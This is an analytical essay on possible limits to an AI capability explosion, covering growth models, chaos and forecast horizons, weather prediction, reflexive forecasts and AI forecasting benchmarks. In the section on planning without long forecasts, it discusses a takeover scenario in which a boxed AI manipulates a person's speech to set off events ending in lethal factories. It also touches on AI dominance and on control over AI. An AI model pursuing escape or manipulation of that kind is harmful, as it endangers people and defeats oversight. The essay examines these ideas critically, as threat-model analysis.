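# What could limit an AI capability explosion: unpredictability, missing knowledge and questions with no right answer

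## What is a capability explosion, and what would count as a limit on it?

A capability explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the ability of AI systems as they help to build better ones. Many writers use the older name "intelligence explosion", and some call it "the singularity". Hardly anyone who studies the idea expects ability to rise forever, but they disagree about what would stop or slow the rise, and at what level of ability. Critics have pointed to three possible limits: some parts of the world are hard to predict, however intelligent the forecaster; much of the knowledge that AI would need does not yet exist in a form a machine could use; and some questions have no single right answer for a more intelligent machine to find.

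### Good's argument and the self-improvement loop

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century and thought it would be the last invention that people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations leave out this condition, though Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) keeps it.

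Good's reasoning has a gap. A machine that is better than its makers at designing machines will produce a better successor, but the improvement might be tiny, and the next one tinier. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis fails, the explosion can fail too. Suppose that a 10% gain in one generation leads to 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Even infinitely many generations would leave the machines only about 21% above where they started. Chalmers thought returns more likely to grow than to shrink, because small differences in human design ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example was Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person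 could not have, but a single anecdote doesn't establish a rate of return.

Chalmers also showed that the argument works even if intelligence is not a single thing, provided two conditions hold. First, growth in some capacity, such as programming, must make it easier to build systems with more of that capacity. Second, the other abilities that people care about, such as doing science or settling conflicts, must rise along with it. The first condition could hold without the second, so programming ability might explode while some other abilities stayed roughly where they were.

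The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term for everything from people doing nearly all the work with some help from AI to AI doing all of it. The AI might design better chips, make training more efficient, or rewrite the software through which a model uses its tools. Ord also counts cases where the gains soon fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement can happen without an explosion.

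On that broad definition, it is already happening. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were improving rapidly at the skills AI research needs, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. Two weeks earlier, their organisation, the independent evaluator METR, had estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and had attributed most of the speed-up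 to AI's own work. The abilities are uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI figures in which agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks to do with running trained models.

### The growth equation

Most mathematical treatments start from one equation. Let A stand for some measure of an AI system's ability. Then

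$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left side is the rate at which ability improves. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly current ability affects further improvement. The shape of the curve depends on r.

If a system starts at A = 1, with k = 0.5 per year and r = 0.5, its ability first doubles after about 20 months, the next doubling takes 28 months and the one after that takes 40. Growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes about 17 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is 2, the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The curve approaches a vertical line at that date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Any r above 1 eventually produces one. If r is 0, ability rises in a straight line, and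 if r is negative, it rises more slowly still.

Using the model doesn't require believing that ability can become infinite. Ord treats the vertical line as a sign that something outside the equation must limit growth before the date it marks. One candidate is the time each cycle of the loop takes, which can hardly shrink to zero.

What would put r above 1? Ord traces a common answer to a model of research by the economist Charles Jones, which has two sources of drag. Twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. An exponent λ, at most 1, expresses this. And as people find the easy ideas, the remaining ones get harder to find, at a rate β. In an economy of human researchers these drags are enough to prevent explosive growth unless the number of researchers keeps rising. When AI systems do the research,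 however, any gain in their efficiency also adds to the amount of research labour, since the same computers can now run more of it. With the supply of computers held fixed, the exponent comes out as

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$$

so growth is explosive when λ is greater than β. In words, the extra labour has to outrun the rising difficulty of the ideas. In this version A measures efficiency and not intelligence, a weakness that Ord points out. A system might come to do the same work a thousand times more cheaply without being able to do anything new.

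Sceptics expect diminishing returns to prevent a capability explosion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis gives the main historical evidence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and the intelligence of computers has plainly not grown by that much. Exponential improvements in hardware brought only linear gains in performance on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

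This is good evidence that additional raw computing power yields less and less on those scales. It is weaker evidence about r, because the result depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess strength, for instance, is usually measured by Elo rating, which Ord notes is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. If a program's Elo rating rises linearly, those odds rise exponentially, and both descriptions of its progress are correct. A claim that progress is "only linear" or "exponential" therefore means little without saying what is being measured. The evidence about r is also weaker because hardware is only one of the things that a self-improving system could improve.

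### How an explosion turns into an S-curve

Growth that looks unstoppable at first often runs into something, as when a population fills its habitat. A small change to the equation captures this:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r\left(1 - \frac{A}{K}\right)$$

K is the level of ability at which growth stops, and the bracket is the damping term. When ability is at 1% of K, damping reduces the rate of improvement by only 1%, which nobody measuring progress would notice. At half of K it halves the rate, and at K it reduces the rate to zero. When r is 1, this is the logistic equation that biologists use for populations, and its graph is a stretched S. When r is above 1, the graph is still an S but has a much steeper middle.

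When r is 2, improvement keeps accelerating until ability reaches two-thirds of K, then slows. Measurements from the early part of the curve therefore give almost no information about how high it will go. They don't justify extending the curve upwards indefinitely, but the fact that all exponentials end is also a weak argument against an explosion. As Ord points out, if the plateau is many orders of magnitude above the start, the explosive model can be right about most of the rise and wrong only about its last stretch. The important questions are how high K is and what determines it.

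### Ceiling, speed limit and reach

People who argue that a capability explosion has limits may mean any of three things, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

A ceiling is a level of ability that no system can exceed, however long improvement goes on. It is the K of the S-curve. Noughts and crosses has a very low ceiling, because more research could not improve a program that already never loses. A ceiling can apply to a single task, as here, or in principle to intelligence as a whole. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

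A speed limit bounds how fast ability can rise, but not how high. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, is a physical example, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the numbers. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to grow. But about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without them the figure would have been 0.9946, and the reaction would have died away. Because growth depended on these delayed neutrons, the reaction's intensity doubled only every two minutes. If the prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay slowed the growth but did not cap the intensity, which was still rising when Fermi's team shut the reactor down after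 28 minutes. Yudkowsky warns against reading the pile as an analogy for AI, but it does show how a loop can be both slow and unbounded. A speed limit of one doubling a year, to take an arbitrary figure, would still allow a thousandfold rise in a decade.

A limit on reach restricts what a system can achieve in the world, however capable it is. Ord observes that even an optimal reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. A flawless chess player who starts without a queen will lose to an equally flawless opponent who has one. More intelligence would not help, since the player already makes the best move every time.

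A limit on reach does not by itself establish a ceiling. A system that could not forecast next year's share prices might still do all of a laboratory's mathematics. It is therefore a mistake, though one that is easy to miss, to argue that "nobody can predict the economy, so superintelligence is impossible."

A decision to stop building more capable AI is another possible obstacle. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, a term that also covers wars and other disasters. He thought that if an explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be a lack of will to continue or active prevention. Both depend on what people and machines choose, whereas the proposed limits from unpredictability, missing knowledge and open-ended questions would hold even if everyone wanted an explosion.

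### Dasey's three sources of limits

Tim Dasey's short essay *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* (2025) draws on all three sources to argue against a "hard takeoff", a leap from human-level AI to something far beyond it in weeks or days. Dasey accepts much of Good's picture and expects AI to build better AI. The essay's model case is the later Go-playing programs of the AI company DeepMind. Each new version trained by playing against its older self, and because every game had a clear winner, the whole process could run without people. Dasey argues that most human knowledge has no such clear test of success.

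The first source of limits is unpredictability. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow into large prediction errors, and intelligence helps only up to a point. In markets, a forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Traders who believe a prediction of a crash may sell and so cause one. It is also hard to tell a good economic forecaster from a lucky one, because nobody can rerun an economy.

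The second source is missing knowledge. Researchers publish their successes and leave thousands of failed experiments in notebooks. Skilled craftspeople and clinicians rely on intuitions they cannot put into words. The literature on nutrition or on teaching methods contains confident claims that contradict one another. Dasey thinks an even bigger problem is that in most fields, no amount of studying existing knowledge will produce new knowledge. Researchers have to make and test a material to find out whether it is stronger, and they have to run trials to find out whether a drug works. Those trials can go no faster than the disease develops and patients enrol.

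Dasey gives the least space to the third source, questions that have no right answer, only judgements that are better or worse informed and that weigh values differently. The fullest example is education, where pupils, their circumstances and the futures they are preparing for keep changing, so researchers learn less from repeated trials than they would in medicine. This example conflates two difficulties. Changing classrooms are hard to learn about, which is the missing-knowledge problem again, but disagreement about what schools are for would remain even if everyone knew all the facts.

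Dasey then concedes that the believers in takeoff are "probably right" about formal domains, the fields such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check many answers quickly. A system can propose theorems and get quick feedback from a proof checker. Dasey adds that very fast progress in those two fields would be reason enough for serious concern. This position is close to a possibility Chalmers left open, that some abilities explode and others don't follow.

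The essay mixes the three kinds of limit. Its title suggests a speed limit, its remark that "some knowledge is unknowable" suggests a ceiling, and its prediction that AI's impact will be more uneven than its abilities is about reach. Taken separately, the sources could support the following claims.

| Source of limits | Ceiling on ability? | Speed limit on growth? | Limit on reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
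| The world resists prediction | Yes, for forecasting particular systems | Only if AI research depends on such forecasts | Yes, for plans that need accurate long-range forecasts |
| Knowledge is missing | Only where nobody can ever obtain it | Yes, where progress has to wait for experiments | Yes, until someone does the experiments |
| No single right answer | Only in the sense that no top score exists | Possibly, where training needs an automatic check | Yes, where people disagree about values and not facts |

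The first column helps a sceptic least, because each entry concerns only particular tasks. A cap on weather forecasting, for example, would not cap theorem-proving. To establish a general ceiling, a sceptic would have to show that progress everywhere depends on the tasks where progress has stopped. The third column is the easiest to defend, but machines with limited reach could still be far more able than any person.

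Much in the middle column depends on how far Dasey's concession extends. AI research is largely programming, mathematics and experiments that run on computers, so the self-improvement loop relies heavily on the fields Dasey exempts. The missing knowledge would slow the loop itself only if building better AI also requires slow experiments or judgements that no computer can check.

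## How far ahead can any system predict a chaotic world?

Of the three proposed limits, unpredictability has the clearest mathematics. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. The system may follow simple, known rules with no randomness, but nobody can measure its starting state perfectly, and the system keeps multiplying the error.

### The horizon formula

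Suppose that a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by a small amount ε₀. In a chaotic system the error grows exponentially:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_0 e^{gt}$$

Here g is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time when that happens gives the forecast horizon:

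$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

How far ahead a system can predict grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so every tenfold improvement in accuracy adds the same amount of time. If a tenfold improvement adds one day, adding ten days requires measurements ten billion times as accurate.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calculated how quickly small differences in a ball's path grow in pinball. His simplified table has no slope or friction, only three round disks in a triangle, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them for as long as possible. If two balls travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart, they strike the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points. They then leave at different angles, and the angle between their paths is at least 2d/R, where R is the disk's radius. When they reach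 the next disk, a distance L away, the gap between them is at least 2L/R times what it was. With disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, the gap grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows in 12 bounces by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 244 million. The error is then 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball were heading for the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it.

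Making the launcher a thousand times more accurate adds only about four predictable bounces. A launcher accurate to a tenth of a millimetre gives the player about three. One a thousand times better gives between seven and eight, and a further thousandfold improvement, which reaches the width of an atom, gives just under 12. That is a fair estimate of the most any player could manage, because the ball and the disks consist of jostling atoms. Heninger stops at the atom for a different reason, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing the ball's position more finely makes its velocity less certain. But for something as heavy as a pinball, that principle alone would allow roughly ten more bounces.

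The conference paper *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) drew a much broader conclusion from the same kind of arithmetic. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict and plan, and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better at this than people. Its main example is an equation in which each second's value is the square of the previous one, minus 1.9. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately extends the forecast only from 49 seconds to 74. The paper's conclusion follows only if people can already forecast nearly as far as anyone can, and if the tasks that matter depend on forecasts beyond that limit.

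### Weather

Weather is the best-studied case of how close people are to the limit of how far ahead they can predict. In 1966 the meteorologist Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, which suggested that forecasts could reach about two weeks ahead at most.

Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist behind the phrase "butterfly effect", argued in 1969 that the limit might be firmer than the horizon formula implies. In the formula, better measurement can always extend the forecast further. But small swirls of air change faster than large weather systems, so errors in the smallest swirls grow fastest, then spread to the larger ones. Each refinement in measurement therefore adds less time than the last. If the first added five days, the second two and a half, and each later one half as much as the one before, infinitely many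 refinements would add only ten days. If Lorenz was right, no improvement in instruments could extend weather forecasts beyond a fixed limit.

Later work extended the limit slightly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) lists estimates of about 15 to 17 days for the middle latitudes, more than 20 days for the tropics, and 23 days for forecasts that average many simulations. A forecast is usually considered useful while its predicted departures from the seasonal norm have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. Good machine-learning models currently meet that standard for about nine days. A superintelligence might therefore double the range of ordinary forecasts, or do somewhat better, but could not multiply it by a hundred.

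The history of these models is also a warning about confident claims of impossibility. By one earlier estimate, forecasting from past data alone would need some 10³⁰ years of records. These models learn from about 40 years of weather records, and they now outperform the best physics-based models on many measures while using a tiny fraction of the computing power. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the estimate assumed a forecaster who searches the past for a day that closely resembles today. Neural networks instead learn general patterns in how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, so people were wrong to treat the estimate as a limit on all forecasting from past data.

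Vonich and Hakim tested how long a forecast could stay useful if it began from a better starting state. They ran GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, from 732 starting times spread through 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, then worked backwards through the network to find small changes to the starting state that would have reduced the error. They repeated this over longer and longer periods. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days. In a subset of 61 cases run with more precise arithmetic, they stayed useful for 27.5 days.

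This is about twice the traditional limit, but the method requires data on the next month's weather in advance. It shows that good starting states exist without showing how to find them when the forecast is made. Some of the adjustment also made up for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Beyond 14 days, the necessary adjustments became too fine for ordinary 32-bit numbers, so Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit ones.

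Such results are harder to interpret because AI weather models tend to miss the rapid early growth of small errors. In a physics-based model, a minute error grows by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found no such rapid growth in the standard AI models they examined, and *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent models reproduce it poorly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simplified artificial atmosphere whose true behaviour they knew. In a network trained only on the system's large, slow variables, errors grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself. A network trained on all the variables reproduced the rapid growth, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. The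 version that steps forward a day at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the version that steps forward an hour at a time for only two.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that the missing burst may mean small errors have little effect on large-scale weather in the real atmosphere. That inference is risky, because in the artificial atmosphere the network missed a burst that the true system certainly had. Their stronger evidence is that the adjusted forecasts matched real weather for weeks, but nobody has yet explained how much of that match comes from correcting the model and how much from correcting the starting state. The two-week limit looks less certain than it did in 2020, but no one has beaten it by a wide margin in real time.

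The horizon also depends on what is being predicted. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) found that all but one of the models it compared still beat the historical average at 10 to 15 days in its case studies. Heninger and Johnson (2023) were therefore a little too pessimistic when they wrote, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, that weather simulations become useless after about ten days. Slow, large patterns can be predicted further ahead. The Madden-Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that travels eastwards through the tropics, has a horizon of about 20 days in a simple statistical model and 40 in a full forecasting system, according to *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026). Both figures assume a perfect model.

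### Does foresight cap intelligence?

In *machine learning futures 6*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) argued that intelligent decisions rely on predictions, and that predictions can reach only so far ahead. An exact simulation of the world becomes exponentially more complex the further ahead it runs. A simplified one is manageable, but it differs from the world in unknown ways, and those differences accumulate until they overwhelm the forecast and more computing power no longer helps.

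Anderson had made a related argument in *Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI* (2010). Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2016) summarises the shared idea as exponentially increasing effort for limited benefits. This part of the argument applies even without chaos. If every step of a plan opens ten possibilities, looking five steps ahead means checking 100,000 of them and looking six steps ahead means checking a million, so a machine with ten times the computing power can look only one step further.

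*Limits of the Technological Singularity* offers evidence for this from chess. In its experiment, the chess program Stockfish searched for the next move in 100 half-finished games, with various limits on how many positions it could examine. The program was about as likely to find the best move after 8 million positions as after a billion. But the "best" move was defined as Stockfish's own choice after a still longer search, and the paper mentions that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which judges positions with a neural network, had decisively beaten Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. The experiment therefore shows how much one program gains from more searching, but little about how well chess can be played. A small edge in foresight can also be a large advantage in a contest. The paper concedes that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of games.

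Lawrence compared intelligence to precision in engineering. Machine tools made better machine tools until they far surpassed human hands, but nobody can machine a part with infinite precision, so improvement must level off somewhere. Bostrom thought this would happen far above human intelligence. Lawrence still tended to agree, but doubted that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom suggested.

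Sotala's reply also distinguishes having a limit from being near it. Like Chalmers, Sotala doubts that evolution stopped close to the limit, because human brains have had to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy. Sotala cites work by the psychologist Gary Klein suggesting that people's mental simulations usually handle only about three causes and six steps. A machine could handle far more. The limits of a field also move as its tools improve. Weather forecasting, for example, was largely guesswork before modern meteorology.

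Sotala replies that experts seldom work from long forecasts, and retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet. The lieutenant couldn't say what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed moments later because the real fire was in the basement. Nobody had predicted the collapse, but the lieutenant noticed that the situation didn't match expectations and reacted in time. Sotala accepts that no AI could make one plan that covers every possibility, but expects that one could adapt to events faster than its opponents.

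An early version of the paper made the stronger claim that AI systems might plausibly become dominant within days or weeks. The revised abstract sensibly omits this. Intelligence could still grow slowly even if prediction sets no tight limit on it.

### Planning without a long forecast

Heninger's pinball article includes a good objection to generalizing too much from the game. Some people are much better at pinball than others, although none can predict a dozen bounces. Professionals avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper, aiming for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball, and then repeating the shot.

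In a comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that someone with a trustworthy superintelligent adviser would ask it for plans that solve their problems, not for predictions of unpredictable things. The adviser would then come up with plans that didn't rely on such predictions. People already do this with the weather. An engineer designing a bridge needs to know how strong the worst gale in a century is likely to be, but doesn't need its date. Heninger and Johnson agree that the statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable after its particular path has become unknowable, though in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably.

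A system can also keep control beyond its prediction horizon by repeatedly correcting course. Suppose a pinball player could measure and nudge the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre after every second bounce. The error would grow to about 2.5 mm between corrections, much less than the size of a disk, so the player could keep the ball among the disks indefinitely. Without corrections, even a launcher a million times more accurate would give the player only 12 bounces. The horizon only has to be longer than the wait until the next correction, however long the game lasts.

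Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. Since tiny differences have large effects later, a controller who knows the system well can steer it with tiny pushes. Some chaotic systems can be controlled without a forecast. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is a standard classroom example of chaos, but vibrating its pivot fast enough can hold it upright.

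These methods only work while the planner can observe the system and act on it. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes that anyone trying to control the weather, such as by seeding clouds, would have to adjust their efforts every day. Opponents make control harder because, as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, they can cancel small pushes with frequent corrections of their own and base their decisions on random numbers that no one else can predict.

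Chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions with no chance to intervene. AI Impacts describes one such story, where an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a series of events that no human could follow, ending in tiny factories capable of killing everyone. No intelligence could plan that from inside the box. An AI that could watch events and intervene again would face a much easier problem.

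People have built cities and travelled to the Moon despite forecasting a chaotic world badly, so limits on prediction don't by themselves rule out large achievements. Anyone arguing that chaos caps intelligence near the human level would have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth exploiting. In the last few years, neural networks have found useful patterns in weather data that meteorologists had held for decades, which suggests that many such regularities remain to be found.

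Heninger and Johnson also raise the possibility that chaos in the brain limits ability more directly. Individual neurons can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts puts the typical timescale of this chaos at less than a second. Even an excellent simulation of a particular brain might therefore soon diverge from the original. That would seriously hinder building AI by copying brains, but today's leading systems aren't built that way. If thinking merely needs some unpredictability, a random number generator can supply it. Heninger and Johnson think it plausible that some human abilities depend more deeply on amplified atomic-scale uncertainty, but they don't identify one that a computer would lack.

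Chaos still limits how accurate some predictions can be, and intelligence helps less wherever success depends on those predictions. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman go further, arguing that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and rules of thumb take over. They conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts also argues that chaos limits prediction, but finds that conclusion unlikely. Good rules of thumb are themselves hard to discover, and many of the things people do badly don't seem to be inherently unpredictable.

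## Would a smarter forecaster make people and markets predictable?

Predicting people and markets is hard for reasons besides chaos. Unlike storms, people react to forecasts about themselves, and some have good reasons to be unpredictable. More intelligence would remove only some of these obstacles.

### Irreducible error

Suppose that a forecaster wants to know whether a tenant will lose their home next year. Let Y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, let X stand for everything the forecaster knows, and let f(X) be the probability they give. The average squared error splits into two parts:

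$$E[(Y-f(X))^2] = E[(Y-p(X))^2] + E[(p(X)-f(X))^2]$$

Here p(X) is the true eviction rate among tenants who look identical on the available information. The last term measures how far the forecast is from that rate, and a perfect method would reduce it to zero. The term before it is the irreducible error, which no method can lower. If 30% of these tenants are evicted, the best possible forecast is 30%, and its average squared error is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. A forecaster who says 40% has an error of 0.22, so a superintelligence could improve on that forecast by only 0.01.

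The error is irreducible only for a given X. If the forecaster learns that the tenant's employer is about to close, X changes and so does the limit. A smarter forecaster might therefore do better indirectly, by working out which facts are worth collecting.

The best-known attempt to find this limit for human lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020) by the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues. They gave researchers data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families from the birth of a child around 2000 and had gathered nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. They asked the researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction, and withheld some of the answers to test the predictions.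 The best of the 160 teams accounted for about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

We would expect this result if the teams had found most of the signal in the data and the remaining variation came from things the data left out. No analysis of a nine-year-old's file could reveal a car accident three years later. But the result doesn't prove that so much of a life is unpredictable in principle. A few thousand families are a small sample for a model with 13,000 variables to learn from, so more families might have reduced the error. The study also recorded only what its designers thought to ask.

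### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose 20% of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast frightens others into withdrawing too, so the share who withdraw becomes 20% plus half the forecast. A forecaster who publishes 20% will see 30% withdraw, and one who anticipates this and publishes 30% will see 35% withdraw. The forecaster can be right by publishing 40%, the only number that accounts for its own effect, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%.

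In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists under quite general conditions. On a graph with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. The curve showing the outcome after people react to each forecast starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so if it has no jumps it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Finding that point requires knowing how people will react, and a more intelligent forecaster might well be better at predicting that.

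If the reaction does jump, there may be no such point. Say that police guard a warehouse whenever the published chance of a burglary is 50% or more, and that guards cut the real chance from 80% to 20%. Any published forecast of 50% or more is then too high, and any lower one is too low, so even a perfectly intelligent forecaster couldn't publish a correct one. A forecaster who told nobody could still correctly expect 80%. The police could also make a correct public forecast possible by tossing a coin to decide whether to guard the warehouse when the published figure is exactly 50%, since the real chance would then be 50% too.

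When people react to a forecast, more than one forecast can be correct. If all of a bank's customers withdraw their money when the published chance of a run is above 50%, and none do otherwise, then forecasts of 0% and 100% would each prove correct if published, and a trusted forecaster could choose which comes true. The economist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes Carissa Véliz's remark that the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow "is to make them be there". People's reactions to forecasts can limit a forecaster's accuracy while increasing its power over what happens.

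In markets, reflexivity makes a good prediction less useful once it is shared. If a trusted forecaster announces that a £100 share will be worth £120 next week, buyers push the price close to £120 today, leaving little of the rise for next week. A trader who keeps the prediction private can profit from it, but their own purchases also raise the price, so each further pound invested earns less. Trading on a forecast would therefore make the market less predictable, even for a very good forecaster.

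### Opponents who randomise

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose that the second player tosses a fair coin. If the first player chooses heads with probability q, their chance of winning is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever q is. The most intelligent player imaginable does no better than a child.

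The guarantee depends on tossing a real coin, because people who try to behave randomly tend to fall into patterns. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a simple machine that looked for such patterns and won more often than it lost against human players. A far more capable system would presumably win even more often, but it would lose that advantage if its opponents started tossing coins.

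Randomising a choice stops an opponent from predicting it but doesn't make the players equally strong. A weak tennis player who serves left or right at random will still lose to a champion, who doesn't need to guess the direction to return the ball. Matching pennies is an extreme case because only the guess matters. In most conflicts the stronger side can also gain from better equipment or options, and randomising takes away only what that side would have gained from foresight.

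### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

These arguments show that limits exist but not how close people are to them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that machines beat people overwhelmingly at chess because it rewards speed, and that few real-world mental tasks are like chess. In many other areas, they expected irreducible error to be high and human performance to be "essentially near that limit".

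They named two such areas: persuading people to act against their own interests, and forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In forecasting, they predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of humans, and especially teams with simple automated tools.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their prediction needed sharpening because they had not settled how much to allow for well-known minor human weaknesses. One is poor calibration, as when events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen only 70% of the time. It is unclear whether an AI win due only to better calibration would count against the prediction. A tie or a small AI lead would be consistent with it. To refute it, an AI would have to beat good human teams by a meaningful margin.

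### How to score a forecast

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting predictions from political and economic experts, and reported in 2005 that they did barely better than chance. He and others later identified a small group of people who were consistently good at forecasting, whom he called superforecasters. AI forecasts are usually compared with theirs.

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which LSE's *Who is the better forecaster* (2023) used to compare GPT-4 with a human crowd. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

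ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, converts this into an index:

$$\text{Index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answered 50% would score 50. The institute adjusts the Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions before converting them to this scale. In October 2026, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general-purpose language models without special tuning. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to every event in a long list, if all of them happened. Even the best forecasters are closer to 50 than to 100, but nobody knows how much higher anyone could score.

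### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasted two predictions of when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. Nine months later, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

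The institute's evidence for parity was that it could not statistically distinguish the best systems from the superforecasters. For Cassi the p-value was 0.41, which means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than showing that there is none, and the institute wrote only that parity was likely.

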